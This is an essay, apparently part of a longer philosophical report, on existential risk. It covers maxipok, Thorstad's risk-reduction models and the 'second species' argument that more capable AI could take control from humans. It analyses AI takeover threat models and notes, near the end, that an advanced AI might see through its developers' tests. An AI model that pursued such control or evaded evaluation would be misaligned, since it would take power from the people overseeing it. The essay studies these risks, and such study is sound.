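Bostrom's rule for acting on this argument is *maxipok*, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is for people who are trying to do good impartially, without favouring anyone because of who they are or when they live. Bostrom called it at best a rule of thumb. But *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts that he also wrote that, for utilitarians who want to maximise total expected happiness, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

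In 2002 Bostrom gave another reason for treating existential risks differently. People learned to cope with epidemics, car accidents and volcanic eruptions by trial and error, limiting the damage and correcting what went wrong. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, and people living under a permanent tyranny might understand the mistake that led to it but be unable to correct it. People therefore have to foresee these dangers and pay for precautions. Their instincts and institutions may be poorly suited to this, since both developed in response to disasters from which societies recovered.

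Bostrom's example of the first man-made existential risk is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk, because people can only act on what they know at the time.

This is a good reason for caution, though it applies more to some hazards than others. People can learn something about large asteroids and severe epidemics from smaller ones, as Bostrom accepts in the case of asteroids. Where a danger has no milder form, people also can't learn by trial and error which precautions work, which makes the third premise harder to establish.

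Bostrom also points out that reducing existential risk is a global public good, so everyone benefits whether or not they help pay for it. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people would pay the full cost of its own precautions but receive only about 4 per cent of the benefit to people now alive. Countries will therefore tend to spend too little, even if we count only the benefit to people now alive and ignore future generations.

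In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill uses an ordinary cost-benefit calculation to suggest how much people might be willing to spend on reducing such risks. The United States government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, lowering the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth over $1 trillion to Americans alone. Tremlett, who organised the discussion, doubts that the $10 million figure means much here, because officials use it to choose between much smaller safety measures. Even at a hundredth of that value, the calculation would justify spending billions of dollars without counting any future lives. However, it would also justify spending on any other disaster that threatened as many people, so it gives permanent losses no priority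 of their own.

### What extinction takes away

The first two premises treat extinction as bad partly because of what never happens afterwards. Torres sorts the possible views about this by distinguishing the process of *going extinct* from the state of *being extinct*.

People with *equivalence* views think extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. On this view, a war that killed everyone would be the worst war because it would have the most victims, but the empty world afterwards would add nothing to the harm. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last generation lived comfortably, nothing bad would have happened.

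People with *further-loss* views think that being extinct is also bad. Parfit is the best-known example. Sidgwick, too, called a universal refusal to have children the greatest conceivable crime, even though it need not hurt anyone alive.

*Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue existing. The philosopher David Benatar argues that when nobody exists, the absence of pain is good, while the absence of pleasure is not bad. Others point to the suffering in the world, or to the damage humans do to other species. Nearly all pro-extinctionists oppose killing anyone, and would prefer humanity to end through people choosing not to have children.

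Elizabeth Finneron-Burns derives an equivalence view from contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist cannot object to a principle, so only its effects on actual people can give anyone a reason to reject it. If a principle allowed extinction but caused no involuntary harm to people alive at the time, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong.

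Someone who holds an equivalence view can still work hard to prevent extinction. Torres, who holds one, stresses that the deaths of eight billion people would be worse than anyone can imagine. The victims might also suffer in a way victims of other disasters do not, because they would know that nothing they cared about would go on. But an equivalence view does not count the enormous number of future lives, so it gives extinction no priority over a disaster that leaves survivors but has the same expected number of deaths.

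Equivalence views do much less to weaken the case against a permanent tyranny, which would have living victims in every generation. (There is a separate puzzle about whether those victims could complain, if they would never have been born without the tyranny.)

One can also believe in a further loss without adding up future happiness. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. People value singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, all of which would disappear with humanity, so they have a reason to regret extinction even if they do not think extra happy people make the world better.

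Scheffler's argument, like Adams's account of the human project, gives a reason beyond the number of deaths why many people would find extinction terrible. But the loss he describes does not double if the future population doubles. It may justify a strong concern for humanity's survival, but not multiplying by 10^16. Only a view that adds up future welfare makes the loss from extinction more than a million times as large as the loss of everyone now alive.

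### How much a reduction in risk gains

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future welfare counts in full, but he disputes how much of it anyone can save. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that a high level of existential risk can make reducing it less important. People often assume the reverse, as Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) notes.

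He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. In every century there is the same chance, *r*, of extinction, and nothing has any value afterwards. The expected value of the future is each century's value multiplied by the chance of surviving that far:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth 4v if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999v if it is 0.1 per cent.

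Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gets this century's value, v, and can expect v(1 − r) ÷ r from later centuries. These add up to v ÷ r, so the gain is:

fr × (v ÷ r) = fv

The level of risk cancels out. When the risk is high, cutting it by a tenth makes a bigger difference to humanity's chance of surviving the century, but humanity can then expect a shorter future. For a cut of one tenth:

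Risk of 20 per cent: 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v
Risk of 2 per cent: 0.002 × 50v = 0.1v

Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

A tenth of the value of a century of human life is still a great deal. If v is eight billion lives, 0.1v is 800 million. But few projects could cut the whole world's risk by a tenth. Thorstad considers one that cuts it by a trillionth. By the same measure, that would gain less than a hundredth of a life, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

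If people instead reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is smaller when the starting risk is higher. Taking one point off a 20 per cent risk gains 0.05v, compared with 0.5v for a 2 per cent risk.

Thorstad then supposes that later centuries are more valuable than this one, perhaps because more people live in them or people's lives are better. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the value of a century stays the same, or if it grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, the square of that number or its cube. The value of a civilisation that spread through space at a steady speed in every direction might grow roughly with the cube, because the volume it occupied would.

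| Growth in the value of a century | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | About 75 million v |

Growth helps most when the risk is low, because humanity is likely to reach the more valuable centuries only then. Without growth, even a permanent reduction in risk may add little value. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century gains about 0.56v, while cutting it by nine-tenths gains 45v.

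### If the danger is temporary

Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a *time of perils*, in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If it survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it gets v now and can expect 9,999v afterwards, or 10,000v in all. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, so the gain is:

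0.02 × 10,000v = 200v

That is 2,000 times the gain under a constant risk. This larger gain depends on the danger ending soon and on the later risk being very low, as the next table shows. As before, the present risk is 20 per cent per century, and people cut this century's risk by a tenth. Thorstad calculated every row except the first, which follows from the same formula.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1 in 100 per century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
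|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but who will have a long and happy life if they survive it. Their chance of reaching Monday is 64 per cent, and it makes sense for them to spend a lot on improving that chance. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

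### Reasons to expect safety later

A fall from 20 per cent to 1 in 10,000 is a 2,000-fold reduction. The lower figure is also Ord's estimate of the risk from nature alone over the next century, so reaching it would require eliminating almost all human-made risk.

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks humanity could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people did not change much. Thorstad asks how far such changes could reduce the risk. India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population. Even if each now cares only about its own citizens, uniting with everyone else would multiply the number of people it cared about by less than seven. For a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, the number would rise 20-fold. Thorstad takes 20 as the upper limit on how much unity could multiply the importance of reducing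 risk, which is far short of 2,000. This is only a rough comparison, since a 20-fold increase in concern could reduce risk by more or less than a factor of 20. For example, a single effective treaty might remove a danger entirely. But Thorstad is right that Sagan and Ord say little about how greater wisdom would reduce risk so much and so quickly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people become richer, additional goods matter less to them and they have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should move workers and research from producing goods to improving safety. In his economic model, risk may rise for several centuries, but under certain assumptions it then falls towards zero.

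Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for later safety, but he has several doubts about it. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption creates the risk, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered diseases mainly blame new technology. Safety research also produces new technology, which can be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks developing one would be a bad idea. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but in practice each country would prefer others to pay for safety.

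Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer such a disaster at about the same time. But it would do little to protect against human-made dangers, which account for nearly all of Ord's one-in-six estimate. A pathogen could travel between neighbouring planets, and a hostile AI that controlled the Earth could probably reach Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer, but people could not build them for many millennia.

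Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by helping a single authority manage every other risk. This omission is important because if AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, it could presumably also enforce a ban on biological weapons. However, this safety would require the same concentration of power that makes a permanent tyranny possible.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, places more weight on uncertainty. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years. A constant risk of 20 per cent per century would make the chance of surviving that long practically zero.

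Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that the risk will always be 20 per cent per century, but allows a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to 1 in 10,000 after this century. For them, cutting this century's risk by a tenth has an expected gain of:

0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 200v ≈ 2.1v

Nearly all of this gain comes from the possibility they think is unlikely, so Thorstad's result doesn't justify ignoring existential risk unless one is extremely confident that the danger will last. But the gain has fallen to about a hundredth of 200v, and it depends almost entirely on a probability for which there is little evidence.

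The same reply suggests that even a constant risk may be much lower than some people think. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent a century. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this was at least ten times too high. Removing a danger that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction this century gains about 0.01v if the total risk is 10 per cent per century, but 0.1v if the total is 1 per cent. If both totals are equally likely, the average gain is 0.055v, which is much higher than the gain calculated from the average of the two risks.

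### Permanent losses that are not drastic

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that even if existential catastrophes matter enormously, other permanent changes might matter as much. In their example, a strong world government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but permanently makes the future 5 per cent less valuable. Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an OK outcome, favours the government because it raises that probability from 99 to 100 per cent. But if a future with neither problem is worth 1, the government lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95, so maxipok leads to the wrong choice.

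MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of such a choice into two parts. Its *existential impact*, here a gain of 0.01, comes from changing the probability of an existential catastrophe. Its *trajectory impact*, here a loss of 0.05, comes from changing the value of the futures that avoid one. If the original risk were more than 5 per cent, the gain would exceed the loss, and forming the government would be the better choice.

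One possible defence of maxipok is that no other change lasts as long as an existential catastrophe. At Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas attempts to improve values and institutions may make no difference in the very long run unless something locks the improvements in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

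But if nothing except extinction lasts, even a worldwide tyranny must eventually end. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the right rule would then be to maximise the chance of survival, which is narrower than maxipok. Defending maxipok itself requires believing that drastic losses other than extinction can last, but that moderate losses either cannot last or hardly ever happen.

### Whether futures fall into two groups

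Moderate permanent losses would hardly ever happen if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or very good. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim *Dichotomy*. If it were true, people could improve the long-run future only by making the very good futures more likely. They reject Dichotomy after examining three arguments for it.

One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually become an excellent one, and Bostrom has suggested that many would. People in a very rich society might meet their own needs with a tiny part of their wealth and, if they cared even slightly about doing good, spend nearly all the rest on that. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. People can also be wrong about what is good, and might spend their wealth on building ever more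 temples. A permanent dictator might know what was right and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

Another argument is that there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that a fairly ordinary utopia would come close to it. In such a utopia, a hundred billion happy people might be alive at any one time, living in peace and freedom on a restored Earth or beyond it. Few people would trade this for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better, however much better. This suggests that the utopia already has a substantial share of all possible value.

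MacAskill and Assadi agree that a limit on how good the future can be is intuitive, but point out that suffering does not seem to have a similar limit. Ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad, so bad futures could vary enormously in value instead of clustering near zero. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, even a minute chance that suffering fills the roughly 10^22 reachable star systems could outweigh every good future. Humanity's survival would then be bad on average, and anyone who accepted this view would have reason to join the pro-extinctionists instead of following maxipok.

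The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly all the others. If so, a civilisation that did not aim for the best would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Some evidence comes from a survey in which over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical signals that cause them, and pleasure may do the same.

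MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a choice between two ways of spending ten years. In the first, every moment is as good as the best you have had so far. In the second, you have three days of the best experience possible and feel nothing good or bad for the rest. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option probably doesn't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. But people may be bad at imagining experiences they have never had, and MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

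They think Dichotomy fails even if the best uses are this much better, because different groups may control different parts of the future. If people devoted to the best uses control 30 per cent of all resources, and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future has about 30 per cent of the value it could have had. Other shares would also give intermediate values.

A commenter in an online discussion of the paper replied that dividing resources among very many groups could have the opposite effect. The good and bad groups would average out, so most futures in which humanity survived would have about the same value. This is plausible if the groups choose their values independently, but their mistakes will not cancel out if they inherit the same laws or ideology from whoever first divides the resources.

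### A weaker claim and a rule of thumb

Another participant in the discussion thought that MacAskill and Assadi had made maxipok too easy to refute. Their precise version is that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. A single important exception could refute that claim, but a rule of thumb can have many exceptions and still be more useful than the alternatives.

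The same participant defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, which covers things people might lock in that would predictably make the long-term future worse. On this view, most of these would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been without them, so they would themselves count as existential catastrophes. A lasting division of resources between good and bad groups and the world government with its 5 per cent loss could be exceptions.

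The weaker claim is easier to believe, but it depends on how common moderate permanent losses are, and there is no record of such losses to check. It could be right about dictators whose aims have almost nothing to do with anyone's welfare, but it seems less likely to be right about the many laws and institutions that are partly good and partly bad. Even so, maxipok may be a useful guide wherever reducing existential risk has no serious permanent downside.

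MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing maxipok with work on *grand challenges*, events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Both the extinction risk and the loss from authoritarianism in their example exceed this threshold. Other grand challenges might include the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for claiming resources in space.

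Cooperating on these problems may be much harder, because rival governments can agree that nobody should destroy the world without agreeing on which values should shape it. At Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Tyler John said that attempts to change humanity's long-term course are power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified. In reply to a related worry, MacAskill said that such work might still be worthwhile because so few people do it. He recalled doubting, ten years earlier, that anyone could make progress on the risk of AI takeover, and said that dozens of organisations now work on it.

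It is also not always clear how to follow maxipok. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, objects that people do not know whether slowing AI development would reduce existential risk or increase it by letting less careful developers get ahead. The objection applies equally to grand challenges that involve AI.

MacAskill and Assadi propose postponing some irreversible decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims to resources in space or by requiring governments to renew major treaties at fixed intervals. People with different values could support these measures, since each group would keep the chance to persuade the others. But a delay can favor those who already hold power, because it gives them more time to strengthen their position.

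## The comparison between advanced AI and a second dominant species

If existential risks deserve priority, it matters whether AI is one of them. RAND studied how an AI might kill everyone, but not whether one could take control of the world. An old argument that it could is based on humans' relationship to other animals. Humans decide what happens to most other large animals, although many are stronger and faster. If people build something that surpasses them in whatever gave them this control, it may decide what happens to them.

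### From Butler to Carlsmith

The idea goes back at least to Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that appeared less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep there, thought people were already building Earth's next dominant creatures. He argued that people kept and improved the machines that served them best, and that this played the role of natural selection. People also kept adding devices that let machines regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect has been for humans. He predicted that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

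It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, since the letter also discusses the courtship of steam engines. He ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this is impossible, people's servitude has already begun.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, referred to Butler in a 1951 talk. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage.

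The mathematician I. J. Good (1966) gave a reason why this might happen quickly. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so an *ultraintelligent machine*, his term for a superintelligence, could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

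More recent versions compare humans with their closest relatives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks how people can keep power for ever over machines more powerful than themselves. He calls this the *gorilla problem*, because the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans about ten million years ago, and gorillas now have no say in what humans do.

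The name "second species argument" comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo argues that humans have more control over the world than any other species because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He argues that AI will eventually become better than humans at the kinds of task they use to keep that control. If AI does not want to obey them, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

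In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) starts from a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He admits that the argument is "very far from airtight logic", but uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the danger. He also regrets that it presents a new kind of mind mainly as a competitor, because meeting one could be a reason for wonder as well as fear.

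### The argument in premises

Written out more fully, the argument is:

1. Humans control the world because of their cognitive abilities.
2. AI will exceed those abilities.
3. So humans may lose control of the world to AI, and with it the chance of a good future.

The conclusion is only about what may happen. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* gives a stronger version, in which humans *will* lose control and the future *will* lose most of its value. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) claims only that AI will dominate humans. Both versions need more than the two premises. AI systems would have to pursue goals of their own that conflict with ours, and for the future to lose most of its value, what they did with their control would also have to be bad.

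Ngo explicitly includes the conflict in the version he defends, where the AIs are autonomous agents with large-scale goals that are misaligned with ours. He claims only that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all this will happen and that AIs will gain control. Carlsmith mentions conflicting goals in a footnote, as a point he adds if there is time.

The second premise does not depend on Good's intelligence explosion. Russell points out that each improvement in a machine's intelligence might be harder to achieve than the last, so the process could stop. But AI could also overtake humans slowly, and there is no obvious reason why human intelligence should be the limit. Childbirth constrains the size of human brains but not of computers. The human brain roughly tripled in size over the last few million years, and *Machiavellian strategist or cultural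 learner* (2021) notes that women's pelvises had to change and babies had to be born relatively early as a result.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objects that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. This shows that a species can lose control without being worse at everything, but it leaves open which abilities matter. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, but that gives it no control over people.

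Ngo adapts AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. A reader of his report objected that such definitions make intelligence helpful by definition, when it would be better to use evidence to find out whether it helps. The first premise has the same problem. If "cognitive abilities" means whatever mental powers brought humans to dominance, the premise is true but uninformative about AI unless we specify what those powers are.

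### What put humans in charge

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues published a comparison of 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger or choosing a tool. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of these right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. Other tasks were social, such as following a pointing finger, working out what someone was trying to do or copying a solution. The children got about 74 per cent of these right, while both kinds of ape got 33 to 36 per cent.

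The children's advantage was in dealing with other people, especially in learning from them. If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have been ahead on both sets of tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that Herrmann's team concluded the results did not support the idea that humans differ from apes in general intelligence.

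There are reasons to be cautious about this. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012), Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. Ravens have also matched apes. A test that barely separates a baboon from a chimpanzee may miss other important differences. Unlike the children, the apes also had to interpret signals from an experimenter of another species. Chimpanzees have more social understanding than their scores suggest. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020), they look towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object is, even though they know it has gone.

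In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses Herrmann's results to argue that humans owe their dominance less to individual cleverness than to accumulated culture. People copy one another well enough for each generation to add to what it inherits, until a group has tools and techniques that none of its members could have invented alone. His evidence includes lost explorers such as the men of the Franklin expedition, who were presumably as clever as the Inuit but had not inherited their knowledge.

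Henrich also imagines two populations. People in the first are brilliant but unsociable. Each has a one in ten chance of inventing a certain useful device during their life, and one friend to learn from. People in the second have only a one in a thousand chance, but ten friends. Anyone whose friend has the device has an even chance of learning how to make it. If *p* is the share of people who end up with the device, then in the long run:

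Brilliant population: p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p, so p ≈ 0.18
Sociable population: p = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.5p)^10, so p ≈ 0.999

Only 18 per cent of the brilliant people get the device, compared with 99.9 per cent of the sociable ones, who are a hundred times less inventive. The numbers are made up, so the example shows only that being well connected *can* matter more than being clever.

In real animals, the ability to learn from others and the ability to learn alone probably develop together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In zoos, where both live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the theory that animals with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at learning alone. Under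 a rival theory, human brains grew because people gained by outwitting one another. Nobody has settled how much each process contributed.

AI Impacts lists the importance of culture as an objection to the second species argument. It is a good objection to the idea of one brilliant mind outwitting everyone else. But learning from others and working together are also cognitive abilities, and Ngo's version already attributes human control to coordination and technology. The first premise holds up reasonably well if it is about what humans can do in groups.

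### AI systems that share what they learn

AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of what people have taken thousands of years to find out. If Henrich is right, a single superintelligent machine might be less dangerous without that knowledge, because it would be in the position of a genius stranded in the Arctic.

AGIs can also pass on knowledge in ways that humans can't. A copy of a program has everything the original had as soon as it starts running, whereas a human apprentice needs years to learn part of what the master knows. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning among AGIs, and AIs' ability to improve themselves to be important in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

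Suppose that 1,000 copies of an AI work on a problem, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it in a week. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

If the successful copy can send the others exactly what it has learned, all 1,000 will know the solution. In Henrich's example, people have to learn it from their friends, and they fail half the time.

The calculation assumes that the copies work independently, but identical programs may all try the same approaches and get stuck at the same point. In that case, 1,000 copies may do hardly better than one. They would also need experiments to learn many things about the physical world, and copying a program does not make crops grow or chemical reactions run faster. So AI systems may have a large advantage in sharing knowledge but a smaller one in acquiring it.

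Groups more capable than any individual already exist and have not taken over. Grace and Young note that companies are more competent than individual people, who avoid being overpowered partly by judging which companies to trust and making them compete for customers. People might treat AI systems the same way. But companies consist of people and would stop working without them. A large group of AI systems might eventually keep itself going without human workers, and people would then lose one of their main ways of restraining it.

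### What became of less capable species

The comparison is persuasive in large part because of what happened to other animals when humans arrived, though some of these histories support it better than others.

Australia lost most of its giant marsupials within roughly 10,000 to 20,000 years of people's arrival, and the Americas lost their mammoths and giant ground sloths around the end of the last ice age. Researchers generally accept that large animals suffered much more than small ones in these extinctions. Africa, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for far longer, lost a smaller share of its large mammals. Human responsibility is clearer on islands. New Zealand's giant moa birds disappeared within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement, without any great change in climate that could explain the loss.

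Researchers disagree about how much hunting, fires lit by people and the climate each contributed to the extinctions on the continents. In the Americas, the climate was changing rapidly when many of the animals vanished. Human footprints in New Mexico also appear to be more than 20,000 years old. If that date is right, people and mammoths shared the continent for about 10,000 years, which makes a quick slaughter by the first arrivals less likely.

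But hunting need not be quick to cause extinction. Large mammals breed slowly, so hunters can wipe them out by killing only slightly more than are born to replace the dead. Suppose a species has a million members and would grow by 2 per cent a year if left alone, but hunters kill 3 per cent. It shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, and after 1,000 years its population is:

1,000,000 × 0.99^1000 ≈ 43

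No hunter in this example wants the species to disappear, and none lives long enough to see most of the decline.

Neanderthals are a closer comparison, because they made tools, controlled fire and had brains about as large as ours. They died out around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. The two groups also had children together, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA.

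The cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance is much less certain. Modern humans may have competed with them for food and shelter, brought new diseases or absorbed some of them by interbreeding. Neanderthals also lived in small, inbred groups during a period of sudden climate changes, and might have died out anyway. Archaeologists don't even agree that they were less intelligent. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asks why the Neanderthals did not "flick the off switch" to humanity, and answers that humans can foresee threats and plan around them. That explanation is plausible for chimpanzees, but there is little evidence that better planning decided the Neanderthals' fate.

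Mountain gorillas survive in two areas of forest in Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. People brought them close to extinction by clearing land for farms, setting snares (often meant for antelope), poaching, and passing on human diseases. In the Virunga mountains, their numbers fell to about 250 in the early 1980s and have since recovered to more than 600. Only the groups that rangers and vets visited every day grew. It is hard to say how much of the recovery is due to medical care, protection from poachers or money from tourists, or whether it would survive another war in the region.

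Human decisions caused both the gorillas' decline and their recovery. Farmers wanted land and had no hostility toward gorillas, and the people who saved the gorillas could have chosen not to. This illustrates Russell's problem better than an extinction would, because the gorillas may do well for centuries but cannot ensure it.

### Clever animals that dominate nothing

Among nonhuman animals, intelligence has little to do with control. AI Impacts gives the example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them in any sense. Ravens and apes, which perform similarly on Herrmann's tests, do not control the world either.

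Elephants are more intelligent than moths but do not control them. One possible reason is that the two rarely want the same thing, whereas the second species argument concerns cases where interests conflict, as when humans and other animals need the same land. Another is that intelligence may give a species little control until it can accumulate culture, and a great deal afterwards. Humans lived for most of their 200,000 years or more in small numbers, with simple tools, and came to control most of the planet only as their knowledge built up.

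This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the link between intelligence and control depend heavily on a single example. It also leaves a gap, because an AI that overtook humans would be surpassing a species that already has cumulative culture. The nearest precedent for that is the Neanderthals, whose case is the most disputed.

Humans do not control every species they would like to. Rats, mosquitoes and many bacteria flourish despite great efforts to get rid of them. They are small, breed fast and live almost anywhere. Humans are more like mammoths than rats in that they are large and breed slowly.

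### Weaker countries and useful species

Grace and Young point out that differences in power do not always lead to extinction. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today, but they do not wipe them out, and most former colonies have become independent. Even a much weaker group can also do serious damage when it is desperate, so its rivals may lose less by sharing or looking elsewhere for what they want than by fighting.

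The reasons colonies survived make the history of empires less reassuring. Rulers often wanted conquered people's labour and taxes. Where settlers mainly wanted land, as in much of Australia and North America, indigenous peoples lost far more and mostly never regained control of the land. Colonised people also had the same natural abilities as their rulers, so they could learn to use the same weapons, laws and political ideas. Gorillas cannot learn to use human technology in this way, and humans might be unable to learn to use a superintelligence's. The argument also does not require extinction, since a colony that never became independent would have lost control of its future even if its people lived.

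A more hopeful comparison is with species that humans find useful. We could probably destroy most honeybees, but we protect them because they pollinate our crops. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves prefer to hunt the rodents around the herd. Butler similarly expected machines to treat people well because the machines would need people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring. He therefore thought people might be better off as the machines' domestic animals than they already were.

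Butler recognised that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. His example of the horse shows what can happen afterwards. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities relied on them. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work, it had about 3 million. Many of the remaining horses live comfortably as pets or racehorses. People were not hostile to horses, but they stopped breeding most of the animals they no longer needed.

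Most species on Earth are neither useful to humans nor in their way. We avoid jellyfish and ignore most plankton, and a powerful AI might likewise ignore humans. Very few relationships between species end in one destroying the other. Greater ability does not obviously change those odds, because it makes a rival easier to avoid or cooperate with as well as easier to eliminate.

This is a good argument against assuming that a more capable AI would attack us, but the average relationship between species is a poor guide to the risk. Humans live on most of the Earth's land and use a large part of its energy, so an AI with large plans could not ignore us as easily as we ignore plankton. Indifference did not protect the many rainforest species that people have destroyed while clearing land for other uses. The risk depends on whether the AI's goals require things that humans are using.

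### Gorillas did not design humans

Unlike gorillas, humans will make their potential rivals and can try to choose what those rivals want. Carlsmith acknowledges this in discussing the common comparison between AI and an approaching fleet of aliens, noting that with AI "we get to build the aliens". Russell also says people have some influence over AI that they would not have over an alien invasion.

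Dogs might be a better comparison than gorillas. People bred the tamest animals for thousands of years and produced a species that mostly wants to please us. AI developers can make far more precise changes than a dog breeder, and can test a system before they release it. But breeders have always been much more intelligent than their dogs and could recognise a dangerous one, whereas an advanced AI might understand its developers' tests better than they do.

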